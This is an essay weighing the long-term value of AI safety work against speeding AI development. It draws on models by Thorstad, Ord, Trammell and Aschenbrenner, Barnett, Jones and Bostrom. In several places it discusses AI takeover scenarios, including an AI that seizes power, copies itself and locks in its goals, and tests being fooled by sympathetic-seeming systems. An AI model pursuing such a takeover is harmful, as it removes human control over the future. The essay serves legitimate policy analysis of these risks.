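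People could make their influence permanent in stages. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and he thinks people may already be able to reach it. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third, mostly through changes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

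These mechanisms might preserve AI control more easily than human control. An AI that had seized power could copy itself and defend its territory from the start, provided it could give its successors its own goals. If so, *b* is close to zero. But humans who prevent one takeover might still lose control later. If they have a 1 percent chance of losing it each century, the effect of preventing the takeover lasts 10,000 years on average. It would last billions of years only if they also found a way to keep control or created good successors.

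### Competition and reflection

Barnett has asked whether a lock-in event will ever happen. He added that even if one does, speeding up AI might also affect which values become permanent, for example by making people more favourable to population growth. A defender of safety therefore has to show both that some values will last and that safety work would make those values better.

History partly supports his doubts. MacAskill cites religious and political purges as evidence that people in power try to entrench their ideas. Some purges worked. Pope Innocent III began a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. These cases are good evidence that powerful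 people will attempt lock-in, but not that they will succeed. MacAskill replies that Mary died and couldn't choose her successor's beliefs, and that technology could remove both limits.

Competition could also erase early influence over future values. If a group with 1 percent of the world's resources grows 0.1 percent a year faster than everyone else, perhaps because it spends nothing on art or on avoiding suffering, it will own 99 percent after about 9,200 years. If the fastest-growing values are the only ones that survive, a future that begins under human control could end up much the same as one that begins under AI control. Preventing an AI takeover would then make little difference in the long run, though preventing the competition might make a large one.

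But competition can do this only if groups can keep expanding at one another's expense. A world government could stop this expansion, as could borders in space that nobody would gain by attacking. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that future people will probably understand these evolutionary pressures and be able to coordinate against them. None of this is certain. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways round them. Star systems would stay secure only if defence still had the advantage after every possible weapon had been invented.

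People might also give up their early values after thinking about them for long enough. If humans and AI systems would both reach the same conclusions, it wouldn't matter much in the long run which was in charge first. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge much more than AI systems. If he is right, preventing a takeover matters more, because reflection would improve a human-run future but leave an AI-run one much the same.

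Reflection also has to happen before people lose the ability or the wish to change. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, immortal rulers or parents who can choose their children's beliefs might end it. The values that last could then be ones nobody would have chosen after more thought.

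### When the danger never ends

Saving civilisation once is worth much less if something else will soon destroy it. Thorstad (2022) uses this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* against people who think existential risk is very high and therefore make reducing it their overwhelming priority.

He starts with a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life is worth *v*, and humanity has the same probability *q* of going extinct in every century. The expected value of the world is

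*v* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The world is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent a century, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *q*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*q*. Multiplying these gives *f* × *v*. The *q* cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to prevent but also shortens the future we would save. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of a tenth of a point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 percent a century but only 0.005*v* when it is 20 percent.

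Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk much more valuable when risk is low than when it is high. Suppose the value of a century rises with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 5 million centuries like ours if the risk is 0.02 percent per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20 percent. Without growth, even cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

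The argument is much weaker if humanity is going through a *time of perils*, a dangerous period followed by long-lasting safety. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 percent a century until the danger passes. In centuries of human life, the results are:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
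|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be very low, and Thorstad doubts both. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the risk and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For instance, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risk.

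The time of perils hypothesis matters even if we aren't confident in it. A 10 percent chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01 percent per century is high enough to rely on without being fanatical, and it makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth at least 16 centuries of human life on average. If the danger never ends, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century.

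Thorstad doesn't assess the argument that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Such control would be close to the lock-in that MacAskill describes. An AI that could enforce a constitution for a billion years could probably also stop people from releasing engineered viruses or building dangerous rivals. People who expect lock-in therefore have a reason to expect safety too, while doubts about lock-in also weaken the case that preventing extinction would secure a long future.

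Thorstad's model covers only extinction, but the same reasoning applies to repeated risks of AI takeover. If humans have a 20 percent chance of losing control in every century, including this one, they will keep it for only about four more centuries on average. Stopping one dangerous AI system would do little for the far future if other developers could build another a few years later. Safety work would have a much more lasting effect if it also made later takeovers unlikely, for instance by producing methods that developers could use on every new system.

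## What speed and delay change in the long run

If safety work delays advanced AI, it probably also delays the settlement of space. Greenblatt estimates that a year's delay would directly reduce the resources a civilisation could eventually use by one ten-billionth. Timing can also affect how likely a catastrophe is, and even a slight change in that likelihood would matter far more than the direct loss of resources.

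### What a year of delay costs

Greenblatt's figure matches the estimate based on the age of the universe, which Christiano proposed in 2013 in a post also called *Astronomical waste*.

The expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Light leaving a year later would fall about one light year short of that, measured by today's distances. A small percentage decrease in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that percentage, so a one-year delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5.5 billion. Settlers who maintain half the speed of light would lose the same proportion, because the distance they can cover and the distance they lose are both half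 as great.

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and each year of delay loses three or four of them. That fraction is nearly twice Greenblatt's estimate, but still tiny. Ord warns that his limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Wasted starlight adds a loss of similar size, since a star like the Sun burns for about 10 billion years and uses roughly one ten-billionth of its fuel each year.

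Bostrom's exchange rate implies a horizon of one billion years, so a year's delay loses one billionth of the future's value. That loss is five to ten times larger than these estimates, so using it is generous to people who favour speed.

### When arriving sooner has lasting value

Christiano argues in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) that faster progress changes how soon we reach a given future, but not which future we reach. In 2014 he gave the example of someone magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The years from 1800 to 1900 would be much better for the people living in them, but in the long run all the same things would happen, only a hundred years sooner.

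The argument assumes that progress eventually levels off, as it surely must. An economy that grew by only 0.03 percent a year, about a hundredth of today's rate, would be more than 10¹³⁰ times its present size after a million years, and the galaxy has far fewer atoms than that. Once life is about as good as technology can make it, people gain little from their ancestors having started a century earlier. Christiano accepts that faster AI progress would hugely benefit people alive now, but he thinks understanding where AI is going probably matters more for the long run, because it makes a bad outcome less likely.

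A commenter objected that some dangers arrive at a fixed time, regardless of our technology. If an asteroid is due in a particular year, or aliens will find us then, our survival may depend on how advanced we are by that date. Christiano put the chance of such events at less than 0.01 percent a year and considered the effect small. The commenter replied that the risk could total 10 percent over a thousand years. A single year of acceleration would remove only one year of exposure, so it would reduce the risk by at most 0.01 percent. That limit is still a million times the ten-billionth that Greenblatt estimated.

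Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, puts this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. He draws a curve of the value that humanity produces in each year, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An *advancement* moves the whole curve earlier by δ years. If humanity produces *v*₀ a year now and *v*ₑ a year at the end, and the end date stays the same, the advancement adds about

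(*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × δ

If the end also comes δ years sooner, the total instead changes by about

−*v*₀ × δ

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 1,000 a year at its height, which lasts until the end. If the end comes when the stars burn out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 1,000, a gain of 999. But if humanity ends because someone invents a technology that soon destroys everyone, faster progress brings that invention forward too, and the only lasting effect is the loss of 1 unit. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that you reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

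Ord doesn't claim to know which kind of end is more likely. He notes that if the final years would be ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is good on average whenever the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 percent.

Whether an AI takeover counts as an end in this sense depends on *r*. Suppose a takeover will happen as soon as AI reaches a certain level of ability. If the AI civilisation would be worthless, acceleration brings forward the end of everything valuable, just as it does with the fatal invention. If the AI civilisation would be half as good as ours and last until the stars burn out, acceleration brings forward the takeover but not the end of everything valuable. A year's acceleration then replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 500. So someone who thinks AI risk is nearly pure has less reason to want speed, even before considering whether speed makes a takeover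 more likely.

Even when an advancement is good, its value doesn't grow with the length of the future, whereas the value of reducing existential risk does. If humanity will last a million years and spend most of them at its height, reaching that height a year early is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of survival. Ord thinks that increase is much easier to achieve. Permanently faster progress would be worth far more than a single advancement. But if someone else would have sped up progress in the same way a little later, doing it first is only an advancement. This probably applies to AI, because several companies are trying to build the same kind of system.

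Ord's comparison treats the future after an existential catastrophe as worth nothing. He says that if a tenth of the value remained, preventing the catastrophe would be only 10 percent less valuable, and he thinks a tenth is about the most that could remain after something we would still call an existential catastrophe. Some takeovers could leave more, so the comparison with delay has to include *r*.

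### The break-even calculation

The formula for acceptable delay needs one change if the effects of a takeover might fade. Suppose that the difference in value between an AI-run future and a human-run one would last *H* years. If every year under human control is equally valuable, and a delay costs only the years themselves, *H* takes the place of *T*:

*d* = Δ*p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

The table gives the longest delay worth accepting for a cut of one percentage point.

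| How long the difference lasts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year | 10 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 8,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 8 million years | 1 million years |

If the AI civilisation is nine-tenths as good as ours instead of worthless, the acceptable delay is ten times shorter. If the difference lasts a thousand years instead of a billion, the acceptable delay is a million times shorter. A short *H* can therefore make speed competitive even when *r* is low. If *r* is 0.2, a one-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point breaks even when *H* is 125 years.

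The assumption that every year is equally valuable matters most when *H* is short. A civilisation that has just begun to settle space will produce far less in a year than one that fills many galaxies. Suppose a takeover would make a difference only during the first thousand years, and that those years are on average a millionth as valuable as later ones. Then, even if *r* is 0, a one-point cut in risk is worth about five minutes at the civilisation's height, rather than ten years. So a person who expects the effects of a takeover to fade quickly, but thinks the loss of galaxies is permanent, has a stronger case for speed than the table suggests.

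But a year's delay in AI might delay space settlement by less than a year. Building spacecraft or learning to run a society across many stars could take so long that the AI is ready before it is needed, and people could also make up lost time by working faster later. The loss from delay would then fade too, which we must consider to meet Barnett's demand for equal treatment.

### Learning before handing over control

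If *r* averages 1.2 and *H* is a billion years, someone who cares only about total value should accept a delay of up to 2 million years to make a takeover one percentage point more likely. If *r* averages exactly 1, preventing a takeover has no long-run benefit on average, so no delay seems worthwhile.

Delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to find out what AI successors would be like. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1 unit, while an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If we have to choose now, both options are worth 1 on average. If we first learn which kind of AI we have built, we can hand over control only if it is the good kind. Half the time we get 2 and half the time we get 1, for an average of 1.5.

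Even a very poor test would help. Suppose it identifies the kind of AI correctly 51 percent of the time. If the result is favourable, humans hand over control and the future is worth 1.02 on average. If it is unfavourable, they stay in control and the future is worth 1. The overall average is 1.01, a gain of 0.01 over always keeping control. If that gain lasts a billion years, it is worth 10 million years of delay. Even if there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the people in power would act on the test, the test would still be worth 10,000 years of delay.

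The benefit depends on keeping the choice open, since a takeover would probably be irreversible. Learning also has value only if it might change the decision. If every plausible AI civilisation would have an *r* between 0.1 and 0.3, for instance, no test result would justify a handover. Delay could then be worthwhile only by making a takeover less likely.

People might learn less from a total halt than from slower development, since researchers need capable AI systems to study. Some disagreements might remain however much research people do. Two people could agree about everything an AI does and still disagree about whether its wishes matter if it isn't conscious. People could also learn the wrong lesson. If developers made bad systems look especially sympathetic, a test might be right only 49 percent of the time, and following its results would reduce the average to 0.99.

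### How speed affects the risk itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of long-term survival, even when new technologies are dangerous. In their simplest model, the chance of catastrophe in each year depends only on the level of technology. If *X* is the sum of these risks over all future years, the probability that humanity survives them all is

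*e*^(−*X*)

Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it reaches safety. If this takes 50 years, *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. At twice the speed it takes 25 years, *X* is 0.25 and the chance rises to 78 percent. If technology never becomes safe enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for good would also make catastrophe certain, because the risk at that level of technology would never end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but humanity would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, it would fail.

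This model gives no reason to expect that technology will become safe. In a second model, a society decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that new technology would always add to the risk if policy stayed the same. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. It falls fast enough to make permanent survival possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic estimates suggesting that it does.

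The simulation begins in 1949, when the superpowers could first fight a nuclear war. In it, the risk is now about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall around 2049, and the chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If survival means a billion valuable years, that increase is worth 7 million years, compared with the ten years gained directly. Almost all the long-run benefit of speed would therefore come from lower risk. If speed instead raised the risk by a similar amount, the harm would be similarly large.

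Speed can raise the risk if some protections don't speed up with everything else. Suppose the risk at any time is proportional to the level of technology, but better institutions multiply it by 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + *t*, *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and humanity is certain to destroy itself. Faster AI development could have this effect if laws, treaties and public understanding improved no faster than before.

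The danger may also come from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose developers double their speed and spend half as long on each advance. If the risk per year also doubles, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples, the total doubles. More generally, if the risk per year is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the total by 2^(ζ − 1). Going faster reduces the total risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1.

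When society responds by spending more on safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed can reduce the total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. They say this result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. Checking wastewater for new viruses does that, but protective equipment in one laboratory doesn't make experiments in other laboratories safer.

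The risk of AI takeover seems to come largely from development, because developers face a new danger each time they train and release a system more capable than any before it. If they double their speed by testing each system less thoroughly, the yearly risk could easily more than double. It would rise less if each new system were only slightly more capable than the last and the same safety methods still worked.

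Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments choose the best policy for a population that may care little about the distant future. They accept that speed can raise the risk if policy is bad enough for long enough, and they cite other researchers who think current spending on existential risk is far too low. They do not oppose regulation, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that strict regulation comes sooner.

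Their main result also concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas a slowdown in AI might not affect vaccines, clean energy or safety research. They suggest that encouraging vaccines while discouraging work that makes it easier to engineer viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. Their model is therefore only weak evidence against slowing AI in particular. It still gives a reason to be cautious about slowing AI, because AI could create much of the wealth that would later pay for safety.

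Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that the risk is pure, or equally bad. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, and assign zero value to the future after it. If an AI civilisation would be half as good as ours, each percentage point of takeover risk matters half as much as their model implies. People who expected this would also have less reason to give up consumption to prevent a takeover, so growing wealth might buy less protection against AI than against engineered viruses.

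### Risks during the wait

Advanced AI might protect humanity from pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids, in which case waiting for it leaves people exposed. Suppose that AI would end an extinction risk of *h* a year, and that extinction would leave nothing of value. The longest delay worth accepting is then about

*d* = Δ*p* × (1 − *r*) / (*h* + 1/*H*)

If *H* is a billion years, a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk is worth the following delays:

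| Yearly extinction risk that AI would end | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million years | 8 million years | 1 million years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 8,700 years | 7,000 years | 870 years |
| 0.01% | 100 years | 80 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 8 years | 1 year |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote an upper estimate of one in 870,000 for the natural risk of extinction, and the present risk in their simulation is 0.1 percent. Anyone who takes these other dangers seriously can't use the figure of 8 million years to justify a very long pause. The risks that people would face while waiting limit how long a pause can be justified, long before the lost galaxies matter.

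The distinction between pure and non-pure risks affects how long a delay is worth accepting. Delay reduces the risk of an AI takeover, which might leave a valuable civilisation, but it prolongs exposure to other disasters that might leave nothing. If those disasters carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, and a delay would cut takeover risk by one percentage point, a person who thinks an AI civilisation would be worthless should accept a delay of up to ten years. A person who thinks it would be nine-tenths as good as ours should accept only one year. This difference could easily change decisions about delays of a few years.

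The shorter delays in the table assume that AI would soon eliminate the other risks. It might not, and it could make some of them worse by helping people design weapons. If the other risks would be just as high after AI arrives, delaying AI would not increase them. People might also reduce these risks during the delay by other means, such as better vaccines.

A delay could become permanent. Laws and treaties meant to last two years might be hard to repeal, and humanity might then stay on Earth until a natural disaster killed everyone. If *r* is 0.2 and such a future would be worth almost nothing compared with settling space, a 0.8 percent chance of permanent stagnation would cancel the benefit of cutting takeover risk by one percentage point. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have reason to set an end date or state the conditions for resuming development.

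### A slowdown of one or two years

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the most advanced AI development by one or two years. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for countries to cooperate.

Apart from the deaths of people during the wait, a two-year slowdown directly loses very little value. If *r* is 0.2 and the difference in value lasts a billion years, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than one in 400 million. If the difference lasts only a thousand years, the required reduction rises to a quarter of a percentage point. It is also a quarter of a point if the difference lasts a billion years but each year of delay carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction that AI would end. With that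 extinction risk and an *r* of 0.9, it rises to two percentage points.

Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of takeover, so a cut of a quarter of a percentage point would lower it to 24.75 percent, which seems a modest aim for a two-year delay. But delay doesn't reduce the risk automatically. If a slowdown holds back safety research as much as everything else, developers will reach the same dangerous point two years later, knowing no more than they would have without the delay. Delay helps if researchers keep working at full speed on testing and controlling AI systems, or if governments use the time to prepare.

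Evaluators inside AI companies could make a delay more useful by finding dangerous behaviour before release and by studying the goals of AI systems. Coordination also matters, because if one company slows down alone, advanced AI may arrive almost as soon from a less careful competitor. A slowdown by only the most careful companies could therefore make a takeover more likely.

Suppose a two-year slowdown has a 70 percent chance of cutting takeover risk by one percentage point and a 30 percent chance of backfiring and adding one point. The average cut is 0.4 points, more than the required 0.25. If the chance of backfiring is 40 percent, the average cut is only 0.2 points and the slowdown isn't worthwhile. Greenblatt thinks delay looks better at present, though he accepts that its indirect effects could go either way. Barnett doubts that a pause would reduce the risk much. Deciding whether the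 risk is pure wouldn't settle the question, which depends on how many developers would slow down and what they would do with the time.

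## What speed and delay mean for people alive now

Barnett proposes setting aside the very long-run effects of both safety and speed, which leaves mostly the effects on people alive now. They could die in an AI takeover, or of cancer or old age while waiting for medicine that AI would have helped to invent. If nobody can predict how today's choices will affect Bostrom's 10²³ potential people, these deaths become the main thing to compare, even though a few hundred million is a tiny number next to 10²³.

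Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2003 from a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. He thought preventing this would be very important but would not completely outweigh other aims, since poverty, hunger and disease do harm on a roughly similar scale.

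The stakes are much higher if some people alive today might live to enjoy the benefits. A 1 percent chance of living for a million years is worth 10,000 years on average, far more than the 40 you would otherwise expect. You would lose that chance if humanity went extinct or if you died of old age before the technology arrived. Bostrom therefore thought that, on a person-affecting view, people have to weigh these two risks against each other. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his later book, also records that the person-affecting perspective favours speed.

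### Barnett's death toll

Barnett put numbers on this trade-off in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then raise everyone's chance of survival by one percentage point. About 63 million people die each year, and the number is likely to reach about 74 million by 2035, so Barnett uses an average of 68 million. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved them all, 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, would die because of the pause. On the same assumption, even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lead to the deaths of 1.7 percent of the population, more than the 1 percent it would save in expectation.

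One percent of 8.2 billion people is 82 million, so a year of delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 68/82, or about 0.83 percentage points. Eliminating the 2 percent risk would justify a delay of less than two and a half years. The one-year delay for ten points that Barnett would accept cuts the risk by about twelve times the break-even amount, while the ten-year delay for one point that he would reject cuts it by about an eighth of that delay's break-even amount.

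The commenter Barnett was answering agreed that a pause is not worthwhile if it reduces the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives count for nothing. But the commenter had chosen the low risk estimate as an easily defended lower bound, and expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one point a year, which the commenter conceded was a more controversial belief. If the risk is 20 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the first year reduces the risk by 2 points, well above Barnett's threshold.

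The commenter also doubted that a true pause was possible, and hoped for measures that would bring much of the same benefit while letting medical research continue. Barnett's death toll would be much lower if a slowdown applied only to the most dangerous systems and exempted medical AI.

### What the death toll assumes

Barnett assumes that AI would prevent nearly all deaths. If it could prevent only half of them, a year of delay would break even at about 0.4 points. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. But a slow roll-out doesn't by itself reduce the number of deaths that delay causes. If the treatments arrive ten years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year pushes them back to year eleven, and another year's worth of people die first. Delay causes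 fewer deaths if ordinary research would have found the treatments by then, or if most people would never get them.

Barnett also assumes that a takeover kills everyone. Bostrom says it is far from certain that everyone would die, citing Christiano as well as Greenblatt's 2025 notes on fatalities from AI takeover.

We can include this uncertainty by letting *k* be the average share of people a takeover would kill. If *m* is the share of people who die each year and whom AI would have saved, and *p* is the risk of takeover without a delay, a delay of *d* years breaks even when it cuts that risk by about

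Δ*p* = *m* × *d* × (1 − *k* × *p*) / *k*

The term in brackets accounts for people who die during the wait but would have died in the takeover anyway. If *p* is 25 percent and a takeover kills everyone, a year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points. If a takeover kills half of all people on average, the delay has to cut the risk by 1.5 points.

But this is correct only if the survivors get the medicine they would have had without a takeover. If the AI systems let people live but leave them with today's medicine, the survivors lose whatever extra centuries they would have gained. Measured in years of life lost, surviving a takeover could then be almost as bad for them as dying in it.

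The calculation also gives equal weight to the death of an 85-year-old and the death of a child. Barnett defends this by assuming that AI would greatly extend human lifespans, so that both would lose a very long future. Without that assumption, someone who dies of old age might lose 10 years, while the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. The break-even point would then fall to about 0.2 points a year.

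Even with long lifespans, people of different ages have different interests. The commenter, in their mid-twenties, thought slowing AI was strongly in their own selfish interest. Barnett replied that a 25-year-old American man has a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, and asked about older relatives. That chance averages about 0.2 percent a year, so such a man should accept a year's delay if it cuts AI risk by roughly 0.2 percentage points. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would need a cut of nearly 10 points.

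### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studies a different benefit of speed. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In his first model, each additional period of using a powerful AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Using it for another period is worthwhile as long as

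δ × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If *g* is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the risk costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, and the AI is worth using. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and get less out of extra money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

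How soon they stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, and people should continue until they are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop when they are only 57 percent richer, at a total risk of 4 percent. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the average American shouldn't use the AI at all with either value of γ. But someone who consumes half as much should still accept the gamble if γ is 2, because their *v* is only 2.5.

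When γ is 2, well-being also has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 units to the average American today and would be worth only 7 with infinite consumption, so no amount of wealth could compensate that person for a large risk of death.

His second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

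| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich, because in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's calculation, time preference, births and deaths together reduce the weight of the future by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. That gain by itself justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction.

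Jones's model counts people who will be born later, so it isn't strictly person-affecting. Giving the future more weight can therefore lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because the loss from extinction counts for more. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because many future generations would benefit too. The 91.2 percent figure depends partly on birth rates staying the same when people live longer, which makes the population grow faster forever.

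Jones admits he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would want lower limits on acceptable risk.

### When to launch

Bostrom returned to the question in 2026 with a model that includes the option to wait. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

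Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI-enabled medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching would then increase their life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed lifespan. Bostrom has said that this model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, since it leaves out many things that matter.

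In the next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, *p*₀ the initial risk and *s* the rate at which the risk declines. The delay that gives people the most years of life on average is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The reasoning is close to Barnett's. If the current risk is *p*, people should wait as long as *s* × *p*, the yearly fall in risk, is greater than *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁, which is roughly the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well.

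Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to match remaining life expectancy. But most people will die several decades from now, and only about 0.83 percent die in a given year, so his model overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold. The table compares the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives for the death rate Barnett uses.

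| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.83% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 10 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too high, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. Still, using the real death rate makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it is still 19 percent on Bostrom's figures, but about 7 percent with the real death rate. With either death rate, very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can make waiting pointless.

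Other assumptions change the best launch date too. In the case with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, Bostrom's best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount future years by 3 percent a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people are mildly reluctant to gamble with their lives as well, it rises to about a year.

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate either. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, so it nearly halves in 1.3 years. Progress then slows greatly. The best pause lasts for those 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and for 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. Bostrom therefore suggests developing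 such systems quickly and then pausing briefly before using them widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends heavily on the expected burst, and nobody yet knows how large it would be.

People could also use safety tests to decide when to stop waiting. In the version of Bostrom's model that includes these tests, a system launches early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. These benefits disappear if the people in charge ignore the results.

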